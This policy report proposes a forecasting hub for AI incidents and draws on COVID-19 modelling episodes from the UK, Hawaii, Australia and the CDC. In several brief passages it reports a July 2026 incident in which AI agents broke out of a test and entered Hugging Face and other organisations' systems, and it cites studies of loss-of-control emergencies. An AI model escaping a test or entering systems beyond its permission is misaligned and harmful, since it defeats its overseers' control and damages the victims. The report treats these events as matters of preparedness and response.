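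Respondents received scientific papers more often than they wanted, and short policy briefs less often than they wanted. Several interviewees described yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to order more tests, where knowing whether some threshold would be crossed mattered more than a precise estimate. One person at an international organisation found "high certainty" and "low certainty" easier to understand than statistical intervals. A hub that used such phrases would need to print the probability beside them.

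### The UK press conference of 31 October 2020

On 8 October 2020, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the UK government in a crisis, warned that infections and hospital admissions in England's second wave already exceeded the "reasonable worst case", The Independent reports. This is a bad but plausible scenario that officials use for planning. In the week beginning 9 October, academic groups working with SPI-M, the modelling group that reports to SAGE, drew up preliminary scenarios for a new reasonable worst case.

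They assumed that each infected person would infect between 1.3 and 1.5 others, that this number might rise by 10% over the winter, and that neither policy nor behaviour would change. Small differences in such assumptions lead to very different infection counts over time. If nothing slows the spread, after ten rounds of infection 1.3 gives about 14 times as many new infections as at the start, and 1.5 gives about 58 times as many.

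The government had already changed policy by introducing restrictions that varied by area from 14 October. SPI-M produced newer projections on 28 October, based on recent trends and covering only six weeks. But on 31 October, just before Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a second national lockdown, his chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, began the forward-looking part of his televised presentation with the older scenarios.

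*Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) includes a chart with four curves of daily deaths in England, the highest peaking at more than 4,000. The curves were labelled in capital letters as scenarios, "not predictions or forecasts". The next slides showed the six-week projections. Johnson then told viewers that "no responsible PM can ignore the message of those figures", according to the transcript in *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020).

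Anyone could already check the start of the curves against actual deaths. In *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, Howdon and Heneghan (2020) read off the chart's projections for 1 November, when actual deaths were averaging just over 200 a day.

| Model | Deaths on 1 November |
|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | about 1,000 |
| Imperial College London | 486 |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 266 |
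| Warwick | 234 |

The curve that peaked at 4,000 was about five times too high on the day after the press conference. Two of the other curves were close, but even the median of the four, 376, would have been well above the actual number.

The BBC reported in *Covid* that Public Health England and Cambridge had already updated their model and lowered its estimate, but that Vallance's slide did not include the update. The BBC also understood that Vallance and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, had used the chart in meetings that week where the government decided on the lockdown.

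MPs questioned the two advisers on 3 November, the day before Parliament voted on the new restrictions. The transcript is in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). Vallance said he had presented the curves as scenarios, that the six-week projections were more reliable, and that he regretted it if this had not come across. He called the highest curve an outlier. When one MP asked which assumptions made it so different, he said the modelling groups would publish them soon.

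Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, objected to the order of the slides. One suggested that deaths could reach two to four times their spring peak, and the next showed hospital admissions about 25% above theirs. Vallance replied that the two slides covered different periods and apologised for any confusion.

City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reports that the six-week projections also contained an error, and that officials reduced the upper end of the range for early December from 1,500 deaths a day to just under 1,000. According to the corrected slides, the mistake was in the interquartile range, which is a 50% interval. City A.M. described the original chart as predicting "up to" 1,500 deaths, but a 50% interval leaves a one-in-four chance of a number above its upper end. Readers could therefore still mistake the top of the corrected range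 for a maximum.

None of this shows that the lockdown was a mistake. Whitty told MPs that his advice rested mainly on what had already happened. England had 536 COVID-19 patients in hospital on 7 September, more than 2,500 at the start of October and more than 10,000 on 3 November. The number was still doubling roughly every 17 days in October, compared with roughly every 11 days in September. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the latest projections still showed the second wave exceeding the first in deaths and hospital demand.

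But the size of the threat did matter. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, noted that hospitals had coped with the spring peak of around 1,000 deaths a day. If hospitals could cope again, ministers had a real choice between policies, but they could hardly reject advice that hospitals would be overwhelmed. Whitty thought that a return to the spring peak was "entirely realistic" and that the true figure would probably be lower than 4,000. A chart showing only the six-week projections would have supported that argument and given critics much less to attack.

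### The regulator's response and the Covid Inquiry

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, published a statement on 5 November, the day the lockdown began. Its director general summarised it in a letter to Vallance (Humpherson, in *Transparency of data related to COVID-19*). He wrote that governments should publish a model's results, methods and key assumptions at the same time as they refer to it in public. They should also publish the sources of any data they cite in a briefing, and the data behind any key decision.

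Vallance (2020), in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, agreed with the aim of transparency, and SAGE had published more than 400 documents by then. But he explained that much of the data belonged to others, and that his office needed their approval to publish it, which sometimes caused delays. An AI forecast hub would face the same obstacle if its data came from private companies, so before an incident began, it would need to get their permission to publish.

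The UK's public inquiry into the pandemic published its conclusions on government decision-making in *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025). In the report's summary, which East Devon Watch reposted in *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the inquiry praises SAGE for high-quality advice at extreme speed but criticises how it found its experts. SAGE recruited through existing networks, relied on people who could take time away from their normal jobs, and did not systematically check that it had a wide enough range of expertise. At first, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no clear way to see its discussions.

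The Inquiry recommended open recruitment and, according to another post on East Devon Watch, wanted other kinds of technical advice to be as transparent as scientific advice. In November 2020, MPs had asked Vallance to publish the economic analysis that ministers were weighing against the health projections. He said he could not, because it was not his to release. The public could therefore examine the health projections much more closely than the economic analysis.

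Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the Inquiry used a modelled figure when it stated that locking down one week earlier, in March 2020, would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the first wave. In GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Heneghan and a colleague argue that this turned a "what if" into a precise number. They have a point about the wording, because nobody can observe what would have happened after an earlier lockdown. The Inquiry needed to give the assumptions and a range alongside the figure. Leaving them out does not make the estimate wrong, and an earlier lockdown could still have saved many lives.

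### The IHME model in Hawaii

In the spring of 2020, many US officials consulted a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. The model was free online, appeared constantly in the news, and gave each state a date by which its hospitals might run out of beds. Lee and colleagues, several of whom advised Hawaii's government, describe what happened when the state tried to use it.

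Hawaii was considering turning its convention centre or some hotels into hospitals, at a cost of millions of dollars. The IHME model projected a surge that would overwhelm the state's existing hospitals. But Hawaii had recorded fewer than five deaths, too few for the model to estimate how many people would need a hospital bed for each person who died. For states with so few deaths, the model used an average ratio from the seven US locations with the most cases.

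The projected number of hospital admissions depends directly on the assumed ratio of admissions to deaths. As an illustration, a model that projects 50 deaths would project 600 admissions at 12 per death, but 300 at six. The early model also fitted a curve to deaths in places hit earlier, such as China and Italy, rather than simulating how the virus spread. It assumed that other outbreaks would rise and fall in a similar way. There was good reason to doubt that Hawaii would follow the same curve, because it is a group of islands and had sharply restricted travel.

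The state's advisers could not examine all of these choices because IHME had not published its code. They built a simple transmission model with local figures and explained its limitations to the emergency managers. The model showed no surge over the same period. The state decided not to convert the convention centre yet and to review the decision later. There was no surge as large as the one IHME had projected.

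The local model's success may have been partly luck, and this account comes from people who helped to make the decision. But IHME's model also had problems outside Hawaii. Lee and colleagues cite an evaluation in which actual deaths fell outside its 95% intervals 70% of the time. Officials could not have known this error rate in advance, but they could have asked where the figures for their state came from.

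### Why people misread the models

In London, the main problem was that people read a projection as a prediction, despite the slide's disclaimer. A disclaimer may have little effect beside a curve that reaches 4,000 deaths. Nor did it help viewers tell the weaker chart from the stronger one, because the modelling group, SPI-M-O (2020), also described its six-week projections as "not forecasts". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist quoted by McCabe and Donnelly, suggested giving assumptions and results equal prominence in "if X then Y" statements. For the winter chart, that could have been: "If the epidemic grows as we assumed three weeks ago, and nobody changes their behaviour, deaths could reach these levels."

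That sentence would also have revealed that the chart was out of date. The simplest way to catch an outdated projection is to plot the latest data over it before showing it to anyone. Had the advisers done this on 31 October, they would have seen that the highest curve was far above the actual number of deaths, and they would have had to explain the gap or leave the curve out.

Hidden assumptions caused problems in both Hawaii and London. Hawaii's advisers had to work out that IHME had borrowed its ratio from elsewhere. In London, the assumptions behind the winter curves were still not fully public three days after the press conference, when Parliament was about to vote. A short list of assumptions under each chart would have taken little time to write.

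The public also had too many models and no guide to them. Hawaii's officials started with the two that received the most press coverage, and neither suited the state. Nixon and colleagues likewise say that publishing many models with conflicting results and little explanation damaged trust when some appeared to be wrong. The British government did have a wide range of advice, with more modelling groups involved than in any other country, according to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). SPI-M combined the groups' six-week projections into one, but the winter chart showed four separate curves, and viewers remembered the highest.

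### How the Australian modellers changed their charts

Moss and colleagues tried to prevent some of these misunderstandings by redesigning their charts as officials asked questions. Their standard chart showed a range of likely case numbers for each day, shaded more darkly towards the middle. Readers could mistake the edges of the shading for possible paths of the epidemic.

The shaded chart could also hide the peak. Suppose a model produces three equally likely paths, each with 400 cases a day except for a brief peak of 1,000. One path peaks on day 10, another on day 15 and the third on day 20. On any day, at least two of the three paths are at 400, so the median, which the chart shows as its central line, stays at 400 even though every path has a peak.

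The modellers made three changes:

- They drew a few randomly chosen paths over the shading, so readers could see what a single possible epidemic looked like.
- They added separate charts of when the peak might come and how high it might be.
- They plotted the previous week's forecast against the cases that had since occurred, so officials could judge how far to trust the new one.

The last change would have immediately shown that the British curve was outdated. The team found the added paths surprisingly useful but did not test whether officials understood the new charts better. The team could also explain its forecasts in person, because several members sat on the main public health committees.

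From 2021, Hawaii's advisers presented their forecasts directly to the press and refused to forecast more than two weeks ahead, even when reporters kept asking. They also declined to say which policy the government should choose. Lee and colleagues believe this neutrality helped keep the public's trust, although journalists still found it hard to accept that publishing a forecast could change what happened next.

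### Publishing or withholding a forecast during an AI incident

In an AI incident, publishing even a clear and accurate forecast might be dangerous. A forecast that named the type of organisation most likely to be attacked next could help an attacker choose targets. An estimate of when defenders would contain the attack could reveal to the attacker how much time was left.

Forecasts could also move markets. If a forecast gave a high probability that a large cloud company would be offline for three days, the company's share price could fall before anyone knew whether the forecast was right. A similar forecast about a bank might lead worried customers to withdraw their money, creating a second emergency. Keeping the forecast confidential would not remove the risk, since anyone who received it early could trade on it.

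But secrecy has serious drawbacks. The Office for Statistics Regulation argued in *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* that timely publication removes the need for leaks. Howdon and Heneghan note that the winter death curves had leaked to the BBC. A leaked AI forecast might likewise circulate without its assumptions, and the hub would have to explain it after people had reacted. Secrecy would also keep the forecast from many people who need it. In July 2026, Hugging Face's customers had to decide how to protect their accounts, and a forecast sent only to government officials would not have helped them.

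Whitty favoured publishing as much as possible, but he reasonably warned MPs that people tend to read extreme worst-case projections as statements of what will happen. A hub might therefore publish its forecast of the total number of affected organisations, and give details of particular weaknesses only to the people who could fix them. It could release forecasts that might affect share prices to everyone at once, at a time announced in advance. These suggestions rest on analogy, and nobody has tested them in an AI incident.

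A hub that withheld a forecast could still prove later what it had predicted. It could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the forecast file that would no longer match if anyone altered it. The hub would first need to add a long random string to the file, because otherwise an attacker could calculate the code for every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. After the incident, the hub would release the file so that anyone could check and score the forecast.

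### When the facts behind a forecast change

In the first few days, an AI hub would often have to rely on company statements, and companies revise them. On 28 July 2026, OpenAI revised its account, raising the count of affected services from one to five. A reader could easily have concluded that the attack was spreading again, although the newly reported break-ins had already happened.

A chart could prevent that mistake by showing incidents on the date they occurred and marking the most recent days as incomplete, as the best epidemic charts do. It would also need a note on the day of the revision saying that the company had found older cases. The text of the forecast should state which facts it depends on. On 21 July, for example, a hub might have written the following, with a percentage invented here for illustration:

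> As of 6 p.m., the companies have named one affected service. We see a 40% chance that they will name another by 31 July. We have not seen OpenAI's logs. We will update this forecast when either company publishes new findings.

An official who read this statement would know that the count came from the companies and might rise. It is also short enough to read aloud in a meeting, and someone can score it on 31 July.

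Corrections rarely reach everyone who saw the original. The British government put a note on its amended slides, but millions of people could have seen the first version on television and never opened the corrected file. A hub should print the time of the latest data inside every chart, so that screenshots include it, and give each forecast an expiry time. For an incident that doubles every 12 hours, a forecast might expire after six hours. If the hub's forecasts have stopped working, it should say so as plainly as the CDC eventually did when it withdrew its case forecasts.

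## The institutions that must exist before an incident

An AI hub that copied everything the pandemic hubs did well could still publish nothing for the first two days of an incident if nobody had the job of running it or its forecasters were waiting for permission to see the data. The US COVID-19 hub avoided some of these delays because the CDC had already spent seven years on influenza forecasting.

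### What the COVID-19 hub inherited

Several groups that joined the COVID-19 hub had forecast influenza for FluSight, so they were used to sending probabilities in a standard file by a weekly deadline. The flu contests had asked for the probability of each range of outcomes and the new hub asked for quantiles, but the routine was much the same.

The two centres of excellence the CDC named in 2019 also had contacts inside the agency. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani write that the CDC's Influenza Division had supported their group from the start. They also thank Matthew Biggerstaff, who led the write-up of the first flu contest, for many years of collaboration. CDC staff had routinely briefed senior officials on flu forecasts since 2017, so the idea was not new to them.

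Modellers and officials had much less to build on in the 2009 influenza pandemic. *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018) cites interviews in which four modellers and four public health practitioners in Canada said that models had been less useful than they could have been because the two groups formed partnerships only once the pandemic was under way. The sample is small, but their complaint is plausible.

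FluSight had trained forecasters, but few public health practitioners were using their forecasts. In 2015, Doms and colleagues surveyed 39 US public health practitioners whose work included planning for influenza outbreaks. Eighteen used models, but only eight ever communicated with the people who built them. Two had used Columbia University's flu forecasts in a decision. Thirteen named Google Flu Trends as a data source after Google had taken it offline. The sample probably favoured people with an interest in models, so model use among practitioners as a whole may have been lower.

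The hub also started without good access to data. Associated Press' *CDC launches new forecasting center for infectious diseases* (2022) reports that the CDC had only temporary authority to collect COVID-19 data, and that it otherwise relied on voluntary reporting and complex agreements with states. When the government ordered about 6,000 hospitals to report, it asked each for dozens of figures. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani add that officials had to repeat a long process of approval and explanation whenever they changed the list. An AI hub that waited until an emergency to negotiate its data agreements would probably have the same trouble.

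### The CDC's forecasting center

In August 2021 the CDC announced a permanent institution for this work, the Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, which it called the country's first government-wide public health forecasting centre. The center started with $200 million of pandemic relief money and formally opened in April 2022. According to the CDC, the center had already assembled academic models of the coming Omicron wave in December 2021 and made early estimates of the variant's severity.

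The Press Democrat's *New CDC team* describes a plan for a centre of about 100 scientists who would advise the public as well as officials. Caitlin Rivers, one of its first leaders, hoped people would consult it before deciding whether to wear a mask on the train.

Its later funding was smaller. In the CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan*, the single budget line for the centre and a data platform fell from $55 million in fiscal year 2025 to $30 million in 2026. Congress made the 2026 amounts legally binding, which it had not usually done before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026).

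For 2027, the Trump administration proposed moving both activities into a larger health data modernisation programme. NACCHO, which represents local health departments, puts the combined budget at $280 million, an increase of $65 million. But the CDC's *FY 2027 CJ Detail Table* shows no separate amount for forecasting within that total, so forecasting funds could rise or fall without anyone outside the agency noticing. Health groups had asked Congress for $100 million for the centre alone, in a letter published by ADLM, an association for laboratory medicine.

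The centre's staff were also vulnerable. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, more than 1,300 CDC employees received layoff notices, and about 700 had them withdrawn the next day. Newsday reported that the cuts affected about 20 people at the forecasting centre. A federal judge halted the layoffs on 15 October, but the workers remained on paid leave, according to Michigan Public (2025). ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reports that a year later the CDC as a whole was still slow to hire after losing 30% of its workforce.

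The centre was still working in October 2026, when it updated the CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024), a page that estimates whether COVID-19, influenza and RSV are spreading or receding in each state. That month the agency also announced a new tool for respiratory viruses. According to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026), the tool predicts flu peaks up to three weeks early. That claim will be easier to judge after this winter.

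Influenza forecasting outside the government has meanwhile expanded. FluSight again collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies and government teams last season (CDC, *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation*, 2026). In November 2026 the University of Texas at Austin announced a five-year agreement with the CDC to run one of six new flu forecasting centres (Yarbrough, *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC*, 2026). Outside groups can lose their federal grants too, but when many of them share the work, one round of layoffs cannot remove most of the people who know how to do it.

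### The AI bodies that exist now

No government has an equivalent of FluSight for AI incidents. Four existing bodies might run or commission one.

| Body | Present role | Can it demand records from AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests advanced models for national security risks and helps to develop standards | No; it relies mainly on voluntary agreements |
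| UK AI Security Institute | Researches serious AI risks and tests models | No; developers give access voluntarily |
| EU AI Office | Enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models and receives reports of serious incidents | Yes, for those models |
| US "Super Intelligence Force" | Task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence | Unclear |

The task force has had little time to define its work, as the Washington Examiner reported President Trump's announcement of it on 4 October 2026. None of the four appears to run scored forecasts of AI incidents. The EU AI Office perhaps comes closest to a warning system, because a panel of independent scientists can send it formal alerts about dangerous models. But these alerts don't give probabilities, so nobody can score them afterwards.

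RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined wider preparations for emergencies in which people lose control of an autonomous AI system. It found that governments and developers had no shared way to analyse such events and did not agree on the best warning signs. Detection depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks, and there were no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

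OpenAI's experience a year later fits that last finding. Its staff traced the alert of 27 June 2026 to a test and let the test continue, two weeks before agents compromised Hugging Face.

Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory incident reporting, better tracking of computing resources and protected channels for whistleblowers. Several of these measures would supply the data for forecasting how an incident will develop, but their main recommendations do not include forecasting itself.

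### The case against relying on prediction

Some researchers think governments already rely too much on prediction. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticises the practice of ranking risks by likelihood and impact and then preparing for the worst of them, noting that experts' estimates of when AI will reach particular abilities differ by orders of magnitude.

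The UK's risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider extremely unlikely. Pandemic influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting plans did not cover a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

Mengesha and colleagues would instead ask what a government must be able to do in many different crises, whichever of them happens. Their method has four steps:

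1. Write a varied set of scenarios. Theirs has 28, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, so that the set does not cluster around the likeliest story.
2. List the capabilities a government might need. Each is an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. There are 65.
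3. For each capability and scenario, ask whether the capability meets a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. Then score its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three.
4. Choose a rule for setting priorities, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire.

The full table would have 65 × 28 = 1,820 entries. The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each.

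All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed advance preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a gap in any one of them could make the whole response fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every ranking rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis, and it ranked containing deployed models first. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the rankings as tentative, which is appropriate given how few ratings they had.

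Their objection is convincing against plans that depend on guessing which AI crisis will come and when, but forecasting an incident that has already begun is a different task. On 21 July 2026, people already knew that AI agents had broken out of a test. The open questions were how many other services the agents had entered and whether every copy had stopped. Forecasters could have used evidence from the incident itself, and much of the answer was public within eight days.

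Short-term forecasting also fits the pilot's definition of a capability, with "forecast" as the action and the spread of the incident as the target. It could help with an intrusion, a stolen model or a failed service, so a government would not need to know which to expect. FluSight, which the CDC built for influenza, is a good precedent because its teams and routines were still useful when a coronavirus arrived.

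Mengesha and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not determine when to invest in a capability that is needed only in some scenarios. A forecast that an incident is about to outgrow the current response could help with the narrower problem of deciding when to call in reserves.

However, pandemic case forecasts were least accurate during surges, and forecasting does not stop anything by itself. If a government cannot make cloud companies shut down a runaway model, a forecast that the model will reach 40 data centres by Friday will do little good. A hub costing a few million dollars a year would be a sensible investment, but governments would still need the power to contain an incident.

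### A named owner

Putting an institution in charge before an AI incident would cost almost nothing. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led a review of all 23 UK emergency response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues found that no organization was responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require. They recommend choosing in advance which institution would lead in each type of crisis and, where possible, which office within it.

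News of the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the Australian Prime Minister's office, which shows how slowly information can travel without institutions set up in advance. Wasil and colleagues proposed a US hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency.

The AI Security Institute would be a natural owner in the UK, and the AI Office in the EU. The choice is harder in the US. CAISI has the technical staff, the new task force is closer to the president, and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would expect a large role in any intrusion. The president could settle this by order.

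The owner need not make the forecasts or even run the hub, a job that the CDC left to a university laboratory during COVID-19.

### Access to company logs

Of the four bodies, only the EU AI Office clearly has legal power to demand information from AI developers. It sends a formal request that states its legal basis and sets a deadline. That process suits an investigation lasting months, but if the number of affected systems doubled every 12 hours, it would grow 64-fold during a three-day wait for the information.

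Chatham House, a British policy institute, proposes emergency powers that would start automatically when an incident met conditions set in advance. Officials could then request data rapidly and temporarily restrict an AI system's operation, subject to court limits and strict transparency rules. Only legislatures could grant these powers, and doing so would take time.

Until then, a hub could sign agreements with the leading developers and cloud providers. It would not need complete logs at first. Four figures would do a lot for a forecaster:

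- the number of outside organisations whose systems the agents entered
- the time of the last known unauthorised activity
- the share of the relevant logs that investigators have read
- the number of copies of the model that are still running

Agreements with perhaps a dozen companies would cover the majority of the most capable models and much of the computing they run on, and those companies would be far easier to organise than 6,000 hospitals. The hub could test the agreements in quiet months by asking for the same figures about a minor incident.

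Companies might still hesitate to share embarrassing figures, and a voluntary agreement gives the hub little recourse. Each agreement should therefore name the person who will send the figures and how many hours they have to do it. Victims are harder to plan for, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. A hub could prepare a one-page confidentiality agreement to send them on the first day of an incident.

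### Forecasters who can see confidential data

Some evidence about an AI incident may be classified, especially if officials suspect a foreign government is involved. Getting a security clearance usually takes months, so forecasters would need one before an incident. Governments would have to sponsor the applications, and groups such as Sentinel and the RAND Forecasting Initiative could suggest people with good forecasting records.

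For many incidents, commercial secrecy would be a bigger obstacle than classification. Most of the evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion belonged to two companies. Forecasters could have signed confidentiality agreements in advance and promised not to trade shares in any company involved.

A small cleared panel could read the logs and pass summary figures to a larger group. This would give the hub more forecasters without spreading secrets, but any mistake in the summary would affect all of the larger group's forecasts. The hub should therefore record the panel's forecasts separately.

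Some of a hub's material can be public. Mengesha and colleagues drew their scenarios from published sources, so allied governments can exchange them easily. A hub could write its practice questions the same way and open them to anyone.

### A shared format

A shared format is the easiest requirement to meet, because free software from the pandemic hubs already exists. Researchers who had worked on forecast hubs built the hubverse, a collection of open tools and data standards for running them. The CDC's current influenza and COVID-19 hubs use it.

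An organiser first writes a configuration file that lists the permitted targets, places, horizons and types of forecast. The software checks each submission against that file, and other tools combine the forecasts. Shandross and colleagues used one of these tools to compare medians and pools as ways of combining forecasts.

A submission for an AI incident might look like this, with invented values:

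| Made at | Target | Horizon | Quantile level | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July, 18:00 | Organisations affected | 24 hours | 0.5 | 3 |
| 21 July, 18:00 | Organisations affected | 24 hours | 0.9 | 12 |

Pandemic hubs usually identify each round of forecasts by its date, so an AI hub would need to add the hour. Pandemic hubs also store forecasts in a public repository, which an AI hub should not do with forecasts that could help an attacker. These changes are not difficult, but it would be better to make them before an emergency than on its first night.

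The University of Massachusetts group, which has run hubs for years, could probably set up a prototype quickly. Agreeing on the targets would take longer, because companies, officials and forecasters would all have to accept the same definition of an affected organisation.

### Staff for nights and weekends

Keeping one post filled for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five once holidays and illness are included. A hub that always had a coordinator, a data analyst and a software engineer on duty would need about 15 people, most of whom would have nothing urgent to do in most weeks.

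An on-call rota would be much cheaper. The same five people could do the hub's ordinary work by day and take turns answering the phone at night. The person on duty would call in reservists from universities, forecasting groups and security companies. The reservists' contracts would already set their response times and pay.

Another way to cover the night is to work with other countries. Chatham House suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes could host rapid-response teams, starting with allies that already share intelligence. If London, San Francisco and Canberra each had a small team, one of them would be at work, or close to it, at most hours of the day. They would all need permission to see the same data, and getting it may be harder than scheduling the shifts.

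### Exercises

The new Texas centre will run war games for a future flu pandemic, and Yarbrough says the aim is to produce a kind of playbook. Wasil and colleagues wanted officials to hold regular drills for AI emergencies and revise their plans after each one.

RAND's crisis exercises tested how senior officials might decide, but a hub also needs to test basics such as whether the company's emergency number works at 3 a.m., whether five forecasters can submit a valid file within an hour, and whether the official on duty knows what a 90% interval is. An afternoon's drill could have exposed the problem that left OpenAI's report of the Medicare breach unread for a day and a half.

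RAND or Chatham House could run these exercises, since both have experience with crisis scenarios. Developers must take part too, or the exercises won't test the hardest step, which is getting the data. A lightly disguised minor incident would be a fairer test than a replay of a famous one. People who followed the news in July 2026 know how the Hugging Face intrusion ended, and newer AI forecasters may have learned it from their training data.

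### Independence from the companies

A hub would sometimes have to publish forecasts that a powerful company disliked, such as a high chance that the company would soon find more victims. The company could withdraw its data in response. CAISI and the AI Security Institute are exposed to this pressure because developers give them access voluntarily. CAISI has also served as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government, which could make it reluctant to embarrass a company.

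The EU AI Office depends less on goodwill, but it has a different conflict because it can fine the companies whose incidents the hub would forecast. A developer's lawyers might object to sharing early, uncertain figures with an office that could later use them as evidence. A rule against using the hub's data in enforcement might help, though victims could reasonably object.

A university or non-profit operator would avoid some of these problems if it took no money from AI developers. Company employees could supply facts, but the hub would clearly label any forecasts they made about their own employer and exclude them from the ensemble.

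The hub would also need some protection from governments. A minister might want to delay an alarming forecast or cut the hub's budget after a false alarm. A multi-year contract and a rule that the operator must publish all its scores would help.

### A permanent hub or a dormant one

A permanent hub would forecast all the time, covering ordinary cyberattacks and software flaws when there was no AI incident. A dormant hub would have its software, contracts and contact list ready but make no forecasts until somebody activated it.

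Chatham House makes a good case for preparing arrangements in advance and holding them until they are needed. For example, diplomats had a draft amendment on refrigerant gases ready years before governments agreed to act in 2016. Chatham House argues that such arrangements work best if their main terms are fixed, their parts can be adapted to the crisis, and someone is ready to enforce them. A hub's format, targets and data agreements could meet those conditions.

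People are harder to keep in reserve than documents, because forecasters change jobs, companies reorganise and passwords expire. Documents can also become outdated. In the mid-2000s the US government wrote 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues note that these scenarios were still shaping the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

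A slow start matters more when an incident spreads quickly. If the number of affected systems doubled every 12 hours, it would grow 16-fold in the two days a dormant hub might spend finding its forecasters, but only by about 12% in the two hours an on-call team might need. For an incident that unfolded over several weeks, a two-day delay would matter much less, and a dormant hub might be good enough.

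FluSight falls between the two models. It collects forecasts during the flu season and stops for the summer, so its organisers have to get the system working again each autumn. AI incidents have no season, but a hub could imitate this by running one practice round a week with a small permanent staff and a larger group of reserves.

As a rough illustration, five staff at $200,000 each and 40 reserves at $5,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year, or 4% of the budget line that the CDC's forecasting centre shared in 2026. Fifteen staff and the same reserves would cost $3.2 million. The larger team would save perhaps an hour or two at the start of an incident, so the smaller one seems better until AI incidents become much more frequent or much faster.

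Even the smaller hub would need a rule for when to call in its reserves, and RAND found no agreed thresholds that it could borrow. Three simple triggers would do to begin with:

- A developer reports that its agents have taken control of a system they should not have entered.
- An organisation announces that AI agents have attacked it.
- The hub's owner asks for a forecast.

The second trigger would have started work on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face published its notice. The first might have started it on 5 July, if OpenAI had been required to tell anyone. Both triggers would produce false alarms, but each would cost only an evening's pay for a few forecasters and would give them some practice.
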